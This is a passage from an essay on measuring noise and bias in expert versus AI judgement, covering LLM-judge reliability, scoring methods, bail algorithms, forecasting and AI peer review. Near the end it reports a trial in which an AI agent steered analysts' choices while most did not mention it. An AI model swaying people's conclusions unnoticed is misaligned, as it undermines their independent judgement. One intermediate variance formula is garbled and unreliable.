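The right number of experts per case depends on the purpose. With thousands of cases, two experts per case are enough to estimate the average noise, but not to identify which cases are contested. The Decoder describes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology which found that the usual three to five raters per example are too few, and that reliable results need at least ten. On a fixed budget, it is better to have more examples and fewer raters when measuring the majority vote, but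 fewer examples and more raters when capturing the range of opinion. Even ten raters may be too few, since *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that for many common measures, five to ten responses per item can't reliably show whether one system is better than another.

An audit also needs some cases with known answers, to catch mistakes that all the experts share. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) hid four defective problems among the 30 that each expert reviewed for an engineering benchmark. All 15 experts rejected all four. The experts also solved one version of each problem by hand before seeing the reference solution. Of the 504 results that could be compared, 459 matched the reference to within 1%.

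## Whether AI judgement is free of noise

When Kahneman advised replacing people with algorithms in 2017, he had in mind programs that give the same output for the same input, which large language models often don't do. According to Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, Kahneman told the Greek newspaper Kathimerini in May 2023 that ChatGPT doesn't give exactly the same answer twice but still has much less noise than human judgement.

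He was probably right about one model that answers the same question repeatedly. But different models can disagree with each other about as often as some groups of experts do, and one model can disagree with itself about that often when the wording of its instructions changes.

### Where a model's noise comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "pass" a probability of 70% and "fail" 30%, it will fail the same essay in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so this model would pass the essay every time, even though it still calculates a 30% probability for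 "fail".

Variation between runs of one model on one question corresponds to occasion noise. If one model gives lower grades than another on average, the difference is level noise. If two models still disagree about particular questions after enough runs to average out the randomness, the disagreement is stable pattern noise.

The wording of the instructions and the order of the answers can produce either noise or bias. Suppose a model prefers whichever of two answers comes first. If the program shuffles the order, the model's verdicts change from run to run, which looks like occasion noise, but if the order is fixed, the verdicts are stable and the preference becomes a bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels this preference, though Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that it doesn't correct a preference for long answers. Similarly, departments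 that each write their own instructions for the same model are in effect using different judges, and a developer that updates the model changes the judge for everyone who uses it.

### How often LLM judges change their verdicts

Developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the answers of other systems. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. The study used 29 tasks, including writing, coding and mathematics, with two good answers to each. Each judge compared every pair 50 times.

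On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's own most common verdict, a figure Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The flips were very uneven. Each judge never changed its verdict on at least eight tasks, but GPT-4.1-mini reached a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning task. (A rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.)

Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The real figure is somewhat higher, because either run can be the unusual one. A judge that prefers one answer 86% of the time disagrees with itself in 24% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Allowing for differences between tasks, two runs would disagree on roughly a fifth of these comparisons and agree on about 80%. That is close to the 81% agreement between different people that Yagubyan cites from another benchmark. However, the two benchmarks used different questions,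 and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were hard to separate.

Random flips also partly cancel in a total score. If the judge were rerun on 100 comparisons like these, the win rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and on 1,000 comparisons about 1 point. Yagubyan warns that the flips could reverse the ranking of two models up to ten points apart on a 100-question benchmark. That is a real danger with a gap of two or three points but would rarely happen with a gap of ten.

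At a temperature of zero, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, which process requests in batches and can introduce tiny rounding differences that change the verdict when two answers are nearly tied. The order of the answers may be another cause, since the main experiment shuffled it. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected of a judge that always chose the first answer.

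It's harder to say how much the judges favoured the first answer overall. GPT-4o-mini preferred "response A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every response A, so it may have preferred its own style, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These reliabilities are low partly because the answers were so alike, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Yagubyan describes 44.7% of the variance in scores as noise, but that figure pools both judges and both answers to each task, so it probably includes some differences that aren't random.

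A majority vote of 11 runs was enough to reproduce a judge's 50-run verdict 95% of the time, on average. Voting removes most of the occasion noise, but it only identifies the judge's most common verdict. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, and some of those verdicts were already close to a tie.

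Changes in the text being judged can have a more systematic effect. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang spellings and missing punctuation to 3,822 short passages. Four models read each passage and answered a loaded question about two people, such as which of them lacked stamina. They could choose either person or answer that the passage identified neither. At a realistic level of errors, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on about 2% of the passages, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 4% to 12%.

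The typos moved verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people much more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. Noise alone should have moved them about equally in both directions. The imbalance was smaller in the more robust models. Averaging many runs on the same misspelt passage wouldn't remove this error, because it would affect most of the runs.

### Different models disagree more than reruns do

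The benchmarks that LLM judges grade contain a second source of randomness, because the system under test also gives different answers on different runs. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured the two separately. Their benchmark, from Microsoft, includes 120 questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and experts divided the reference answers into 5,414 separate claims. Three LLM judges vote on whether a reply contains each claim. Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of replies from each system and had the judges grade each set three times. The last two columns of the table are standard deviations in percentage points:

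| System | Score | Between sets of replies | Between gradings of the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

These estimates are rough because each system had only three sets of replies. But for every system, the replies varied more than the grading did, so Shaik and colleagues recommend spending money on more replies before more gradings.

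The grading looks very stable, partly because the score averages over thousands of claims. If the verdicts on different claims change independently, a spread of 0.15 to 0.18 points implies that two gradings disagreed on about 2% to 4% of the claims. The three judges disagreed with each other much more often. Any two of them matched the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the claims, so they must have disagreed with each other on at least 11% to 22%. Part of this was level noise, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the other two. (A panel's vote is steadier than one judge's, so a single judge would change more than 2% to 4% of its verdicts.)

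Even after 50 runs each, the majority verdicts of Yagubyan's two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks. Occasion noise can explain few of the seven disagreements, because taking the majority of 50 runs removes most of it.

Differences between models can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Economists have used language models to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same tasks and scoring rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

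Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate AI's effect on the labour market. At county level, the estimated effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant, depending on the model. Level noise can't fully explain this. If one model's scores were 3.6 times another's, the estimated effect per point would be smaller but would keep its sign. The models must also have disagreed about which occupations were more exposed. However, the difference between a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not itself be significant, so the change of sign may be less meaningful than it looks.

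### Models and people on the same task

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared three models with people in an auction game. A seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, from 0 to 100. If the highest bid reaches it, the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. The researchers had data from people who had played 60 rounds, and ran 40 simulated sellers on each model.

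The sellers' average profits were nearly the same, at 33.0 to 34.5 per round for the models and 32.8 for people, but the models' prices varied much less than people's. Three repetitions of the whole experiment gave almost identical results, with correlations above 0.99. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* says the study shows that models often match people's accuracy but not their noise.

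Equal profits are weak evidence of equal accuracy here, because profit depends mostly on what the bidders happen to offer. The reserve prices themselves are more informative. The reported profits fit the lower of the study's two distributions of bids, in which the chance that a bid is below v is (v/100)^(1/3). Standard auction theory then gives a best reserve price of about 42, however many bidders there are. That makes it possible to apply the error equation to the published averages and standard deviations:

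| | Average price | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | −14.9 | 23.3 | 762 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | −18.8 | 8.4 | 425 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | −24.0 | 7.6 | 632 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | −26.1 | 11.7 | 816 |

Every model was less noisy than the people but more biased. GPT-4o had half the people's noise but a larger mean squared error. It still earned slightly more than they did, probably because too high a price can lose the sale altogether, which squared error doesn't account for. These are old models, and the people weren't expert sellers, so the table is weak evidence about today's models or professionals, but it does show that a judge can be much more consistent than people without being more accurate.

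A model that answers identical questions consistently can also give very different answers to similar ones. According to Nanyang Technological University, the models often reacted more strongly than people to small changes in the scenario.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) comes closer to comparing models with experts. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose its meaning from four options. The right answer was known because the parties had written the clause. The 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time, and six language models, run 20 times each, were right 88% of the time.

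One of the contracts concerned unsold bottles, and the models did much worse on a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge for them. Of the 84 runs that had answered the main question about the bottles correctly, 81 chose the same wrong price and the other three chose a different wrong one. Two runs picked at random would agree 93% of the time, so a noise audit would have found almost nothing wrong, even though none of the 84 was right. People did far better on this question.

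Arbel and Hoffman also tested the six models on 119 other contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The models were right 87% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been right on about 53 contracts, and they would almost certainly never have all been wrong on the same one. Instead, all six were right on 87 and all six were wrong on five. On two of those five, they all chose the same wrong answer. In all five, the hidden clause reversed the usual market or legal rule, so the models had probably relied on what such contracts normally say.

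Lawyers didn't answer these 119 questions, so they might have missed the same unusual clauses. Three contracts are also too few to compare the noise of lawyers and models.

Models and experts can be inconsistent in the same way. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, a 2026 study of disability assessments, models and experts rated people's level of functioning and decided whether to grant them benefits. Neither group's decisions had a statistically significant relationship with its own ratings. A model that always repeated its answers would have no occasion noise, but its decisions could still be unrelated to its ratings.

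### Averaging models that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for noise is to average several models. This works only as far as their errors are independent. Suppose k judgements each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the k separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

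σ²(kρσ⁰ + (1 − ρ)σ⁰)/k

Since σ⁰ is just 1, this simplifies to:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging ten judgements leaves 10% of the variance. If ρ is 0.6, it leaves 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64%. Adding more judgements cannot bring this below 60%, because that part of the error is common to all of them. The ten judgements are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, by Arbuzov's formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

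A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. Arbel and Hoffman's published counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.55 between one model getting a contract wrong and another getting the same contract wrong. This is only a rough guide to how numerical errors would correlate, and it comes from one kind of task.

The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model. If 80% of the variance of a model's error is stable and 20% changes from run to run, the errors of two runs have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging ten runs then leaves 82% of the error variance of a single run. Adding models from different developers should help more than adding runs if their errors are less alike and the added models aren't much less accurate.

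Experts share errors too. Averaging the judgements of ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 still leaves 37% of the error variance of a single expert. Whether a panel of models is better than a panel of experts therefore depends on how large the errors are in each panel and how similar they are within it.

### One model for everybody

Suppose a hospital replaced all its doctors with copies of one doctor chosen at random, and the copies had no good or bad days. The system noise would disappear, but the expected mean squared error would fall only by the amount of the occasion noise. The doctors' level noise and stable pattern noise would become bias, because the chosen doctor's lasting errors would now affect every patient.

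A hospital that uses one language model with fixed instructions is in a similar position. Its patients face only the model's occasion noise, which may well be much lower than the noise among doctors. Kahneman's comparison makes sense in this case, but the low noise comes largely from using a single judge and doesn't show that the judge is good.

Shared errors also matter more when people would otherwise get a second chance. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one model that always makes the same decision about a given applicant, the chance is 20%, even though the employers are no less accurate on average.

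On the other hand, a developer can test one model on thousands of cases and correct it for all its users at once, which is much harder to do with thousands of experts. This advantage depends on somebody having cases with known answers and checking the model's answers against them.

### Measuring a model against the experts it would replace

To find out whether a model is less noisy than a group of experts, an organisation should give both the same sample of its ordinary cases. For the experts, this is a standard noise audit. The model should judge each case several times, under the conditions in which people would use it. If staff will write their own instructions, the test should include different instructions. If the organisation will use several models or accept updates automatically, the test should include several models or versions.

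The organisation can then compare how much two randomly chosen experts differ on the same case with how much two randomly chosen uses of the model do. For yes-or-no decisions, about 200 cases would usually be enough to distinguish a disagreement rate of 20% from one of 10%. If the model's rate is clearly lower, the model is less noisy than the experts in that job. Testing the model only at a temperature of zero with one set of instructions wouldn't show this if people will use it with other settings or instructions.

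Like any noise audit, this comparison can't detect shared errors, so it should include some cases with known answers. Arbuzov points out that having several models judge those cases repeatedly also shows which errors the models have in common. If the model has less noise but a larger mean squared error than the experts, as GPT-4o did in the auction game, replacing the experts with the model would make decisions more consistent but less accurate.

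## How to compare experts and machines fairly

In Goldberg's study of psychiatric patients, a formula that imitated one psychologist was typically more accurate than that psychologist but less accurate than the average of the whole group's judgements. Whether the formula appears to beat the experts therefore depends on whether it is compared with one psychologist or with the group's average.

The right comparison depends on what would happen without the machine. A clinic where each patient sees one psychologist should compare the machine with one psychologist, and a clinic that could pay for several opinions should compare it with their average. Likewise, if the staff would run the model five times and take the majority verdict, the clinic should test that verdict.

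When there is no measured outcome, researchers have to score both experts and machines against other experts' answers. Scoring details can also reverse the result.

### Leave-one-out scoring

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If their majority vote is the reference, each expert has an advantage because their own answer counts towards it. An expert differs from the majority only when both colleagues give the opposite answer, which happens 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), so the expert scores 91%. A machine that is also right 90% of the time, but whose answer isn't counted in the vote, scores 87.8%. It would need to be right 93.4% of the time to match the expert's score.

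Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage. You set aside one expert's answers, build the reference from the remaining experts' answers, and score the first expert against it. You repeat this for each expert and average the results. The machine has to be scored against the same reduced references. Scoring it against the full panel would give it an advantage, because a larger panel's reference has less noise and is easier to match.

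This mismatch occurs in Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and asked two language models for the same ratings. They scored each expert against the median of the other two, but each model against the median of all three. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

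| | Average expert (against two) | Gemma 3 (against three) | Qwen 3.5 (against three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Both models seem to beat the experts on relevance. If we treat alpha as a correlation and each expert's rating as a true value plus independent noise, an expert who scores 0.42 against two colleagues would score about 0.46 against three. On this rough estimate, the models' easier reference explains most of Gemma's lead and a little under half of Qwen's. It can't explain the other three rows, where the experts did better despite the harder reference. Haldar and colleagues point out this mismatch and warn that reaching the experts' figure doesn't prove a model has matched an individual expert.

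The experts also had the advantage of a second round in which they made corrections, while the models gave each rating only once. The experts' agreement with each other, on a slightly different measure, rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after the second.

### Who sits on the panel

Five crowd workers rated the same summaries as the experts. Gemma's alpha for coherence is 0.52 against the experts' median rating, which is moderate agreement, but about −0.11 against the crowd workers' median, which is slight disagreement. The experts are the better panel to compare against here because the crowd workers gave much the same rating for all four qualities, as if they were judging one general impression.

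The instructions and the choice of statistic matter too. On fluency, the experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts' rating only 13% of the time. Yet both models' rankings of the summaries were modestly similar to the experts' (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30). The models were mostly stricter than the experts, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect a rank correlation. The prompt may partly explain the strictness, because it asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case, which the experts presumably ignored. A short pilot would have shown that the models and the experts were applying the instructions differently.

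### Matching a consensus and matching a person

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used a language model to rate, from 0 to 2, how well AI-generated images showed what they were supposed to show. Four people labelled 168 of the images to check the model's ratings. The model's kappa against their majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

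Comparing the judge with the majority vote makes it look better than a person, because a majority has less noise than one person. Against each annotator separately, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. The judge was therefore about as good as a typical annotator, or slightly better. Even this comparison may overstate the judge's agreement, because the researchers picked equal numbers of images at each of the judge's own scores. That spreads its scores out more than usual, which tends to raise its agreement with everybody.

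A more serious problem appeared in a later test, in which Xu and colleagues compared images generated from a short, correct description of the subject with images generated from the model's own long written reasoning. The judge rated the images from the short description 0.38 points higher. Two people who labelled the same kinds of images for 40 new subjects found a difference of only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the short description was better.

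The judge's overall agreement with people couldn't reveal this bias. Xu and colleagues had looked for such a bias in the 168 images and found none, but their test could detect only differences above about 0.45 points. If a judge will be used to compare two systems, the best check is to have people compare the same two systems on the same cases.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns leave-one-out scoring into a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test requires at least three annotators who have labelled the same cases, and 50 to 100 cases may be enough. You set aside each annotator in turn and check, for each case, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the others. A tie counts as a success for both.

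Calderon and colleagues allow the model to do somewhat worse than the annotators because it is cheaper and faster. They suggest a permitted shortfall, ε, of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model beats an annotator if its success rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus ε. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

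Suppose the model is closer on 12 of 100 cases, the expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. The model's success rate is 80% and the expert's is 88%. The shortfall of 8 points has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so it is significantly smaller than 20 points, and the model beats an expert who did better than it did. With an ε of 0.1, it would not. (The full test also corrects for making several comparisons at once.)

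Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price. The developer should choose ε before seeing the results. The test is fair in that it always scores the model and the experts against the same reference. But like any score based on agreement, it favors a model that makes the same mistakes as the panel.

### When the experts disagree more than the systems differ

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 AI-written analyses for a lung cancer study. Systems with access to a package of research methods wrote 12 of them, and systems without it wrote the other nine. Two experts who didn't know which was which rated every analysis from 1 to 7. The analyses written with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average.

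A gap smaller than the experts' disagreement can be trusted if there are enough cases, because the noise in an average shrinks as you add cases. If the true gap were 0.39 points and the ratings varied as much as they did here, a study with about 30 analyses of each kind would detect it four times out of five. With 12 of one kind and nine of the other, the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.90, so Yao and colleagues rightly treat the result as exploratory.

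### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

Using a measured outcome avoids having to choose a panel, but the outcome is often missing for some cases. The best-known example is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail. Under the law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues had records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return.

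The records show outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. The algorithm would release some of the others, and nobody knows whether they would have come back to court. They may have been riskier than they looked on paper. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one tells the judge that he plans to leave town. The judge jails him and releases the other. An algorithm that learns only from the released defendant will underestimate the risk of the jailed one.

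Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge jails 15 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge jails 30. The two judges get similar defendants because the court schedule largely determines who sees whom (the pneumonia study used the same sort of near-random assignment). The algorithm is applied to the 85 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and the 15 it rates riskiest are counted as jailed. This leaves 70 people released, the same number as the strict judge released. If seven of the algorithm's 70 fail to appear in court and nine of the strict judge's do, the algorithm chose better.

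This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But it tests a lenient judge and an algorithm working together, because the judge has already picked the first 15 people to jail. It can't show whether the algorithm would be right to release any of those 15.

Kleinberg and colleagues' headline estimates are more ambitious. If the algorithm ranked every defendant, it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures rely on estimates of how some of the jailed defendants would have behaved. Judges released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. A second algorithm, which only imitated the judges' decisions, made better choices than the judges. This repeats Goldberg's result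 and suggests that noise accounts for some of the judges' errors.

One objection is that judges may have been pursuing other aims. A judge might release a high-risk defendant who would otherwise lose a job, or jail a low-risk one who seems violent. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several alternatives and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. That answers the objection for the aims they could measure, but not for others, such as protecting a defendant's job. The measured outcomes are also flawed, since a defendant who misses court because of a missed bus counts the same as one who flees, and rearrests depend partly on where the police patrol. The gains are also simulated. In a real court, judges could overrule the algorithm, and the result would depend on how well they chose when to do so.

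### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

In forecasting tournaments, every outcome eventually becomes known. Researchers usually score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose 30% of the events in a tournament happen. Someone who always says 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose another forecaster says 10% for half of the events and 50% for the other half. If this variation is random noise, the score worsens to 0.25. If it reflects real information, so that events in the two groups do happen 10% and 50% of the time, the score improves to 0.17.

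Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model on this distinction in *Bias, Information, Noise*. In their model, each event has a hidden score and happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect impression of the score. Bias is a constant shift in that impression, which makes the forecaster say "yes" too readily or not readily enough. Information is the part of the impression that varies with the hidden score, and noise is the variation unrelated to it.

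The outcomes make it possible to estimate bias, information and noise. If forecasts are too high on average, they are biased. The more they differ between events that happened and events that didn't, the more information they contain. Any variation beyond what that information would produce is noise.

This definition of noise is narrower than Kahneman's. If two forecasters know different relevant facts, they will disagree, and a noise audit will count their disagreement as noise. The model can treat that disagreement as information instead, but only once the outcomes are known.

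The data came from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the most accurate people together as "superforecasters" all improved the forecasts. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and about a quarter each from less bias and more information. This is some of the best evidence that reducing noise matters in real judgements. The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions, including that impressions follow a bell curve, and the tournaments were mostly about world politics.

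The same method could show why a machine and an expert score similarly. The machine might have less noise and the expert more information. In that case, combining their judgements would probably work better than choosing between them.

### AI forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and language models about future events, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model it had tested, GPT-4.5. Extrapolating the trend, it projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now long out of date, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence about current models. Any such comparison will lag behind the newest models, because researchers have to wait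 for the events to happen.

The human score comes from the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is less noisy than a typical member's forecasts. A model could therefore lose to the group and still beat most of the people in it. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, where entrants compete individually, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of several hundred.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared a group of 12 language models with a group of 925 people. They found no significant difference between the two groups' combined forecasts, but the study's 31 questions were too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

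### What preferences can establish

Many comparisons have neither an outcome nor a reference answer, only a judgement of which of two pieces of work is better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used this kind of comparison on 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts for constructive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review was better. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of the pairs, overall and in every area, such as methods and communication.

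The design deals well with several common problems. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that a review won only if the judge preferred it in both orders, so a preference for whichever came first couldn't produce a win. King and Worthington also tested the AI under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no internet access. In the other, it had a custom prompt and made about 12 web searches per review. The first condition is a fairer test of ability, and the second is closer to how a journal would use the model.

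An AI judge from another company can still be biased towards the AI reviews, because language models may rate text written by other language models more highly. King and Worthington therefore also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs. Dolan reports that the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' judgements are the more persuasive evidence, but all 30 cover only ten papers. Even if the AI had won on all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would extend down to about 69%.

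The results show that the judges preferred the AI reviews, which is useful to a service that wants satisfied customers, but not that the reviews led to better papers. Judges can prefer a confident, thorough review even if it misses an error that invalidates the paper. King and Worthington found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, but this doesn't measure what the reviews overlooked. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI.

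Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can do reviewers' job of improving papers, but thinks an accountable editor should still decide what to publish. Even the limited claim about improving papers goes beyond the evidence, since nobody compared the improved papers. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, is harsher and calls the methodology flawed.

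Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviewers had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by three AI models above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

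Researchers could run a better test by planting known errors in some manuscripts and counting how many each reviewer finds. They could also randomly give authors either the human or the AI review, then have editors compare the revised papers without knowing which review the authors received.

### When the experts use AI too

All these designs assume that the experts reach their own conclusions, which is becoming harder to guarantee. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for farms. The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice,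 a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made an honest case for its option.

The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The agent also swayed analysts who had already taken a side. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

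Because a coin flip set the agent's preferences, this is strong evidence that the agent caused the choices. The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the randomly assigned preferences on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a weakness, but flexible analysis is unlikely to produce an effect as large as 86% against 50%.

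Suppose the experts on a reference panel would split evenly on such a question without help, and that each now follows an agent 86% of the time. If all their agents favour the same option, two experts will agree 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) instead of 50%. A noise audit would show that disagreement had roughly halved, although the experts had learned nothing new. The majority vote of three such experts would match the agents' option 95% of the time. On a benchmark with that answer key, the agent's own model would score about 95%, while an equally defensible rival that always chose the other option would score about 5%.

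However, banning AI can leave more errors in the experts' work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. AI can therefore make labels both more accurate and less independent. As a compromise, experts could record their own answers first, then use AI to check their calculations, with both versions kept. The loss of independence matters less for questions with a checkable answer.

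### A procedure for a fair comparison

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines in AI research, which are the human scores that researchers compare models with. It finds that many were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance, and it provides a checklist for designing and reporting better ones. The checklist covers, for example, whom the participants represent, whether they and the model get the same questions and instructions, and how uncertain the results are.

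Combined with the lessons of the studies above, this suggests the following steps:

1. Decide what the machine would replace. If that is one doctor, compare it with individual doctors, and if it is a panel, compare it with the panel's combined answer.
2. Recruit experts who do this work, and report their training, pay, time limits and tools.
3. Draw the cases at random from the work they normally do. Add some with known outcomes, and have both sides judge some cases more than once.
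4. Choose the statistic, the number of cases and any permitted shortfall before collecting answers. Run a small pilot to check that both sides understand the instructions in the same way.
5. Collect each expert's answers before he or she sees a colleague's answers or consults an AI.
6. Score the machine and each expert against the same colleagues, leaving out one expert at a time. If there is a measured outcome, use that as well, and say which cases lack one.
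7. Hide the source of each answer from anyone who grades it. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, hid the models' names and the LLM judges' scores from their two chemistry experts, and didn't let either judge grade its own output.
8. Give fresh experts the cases where the machine and the reference disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree.
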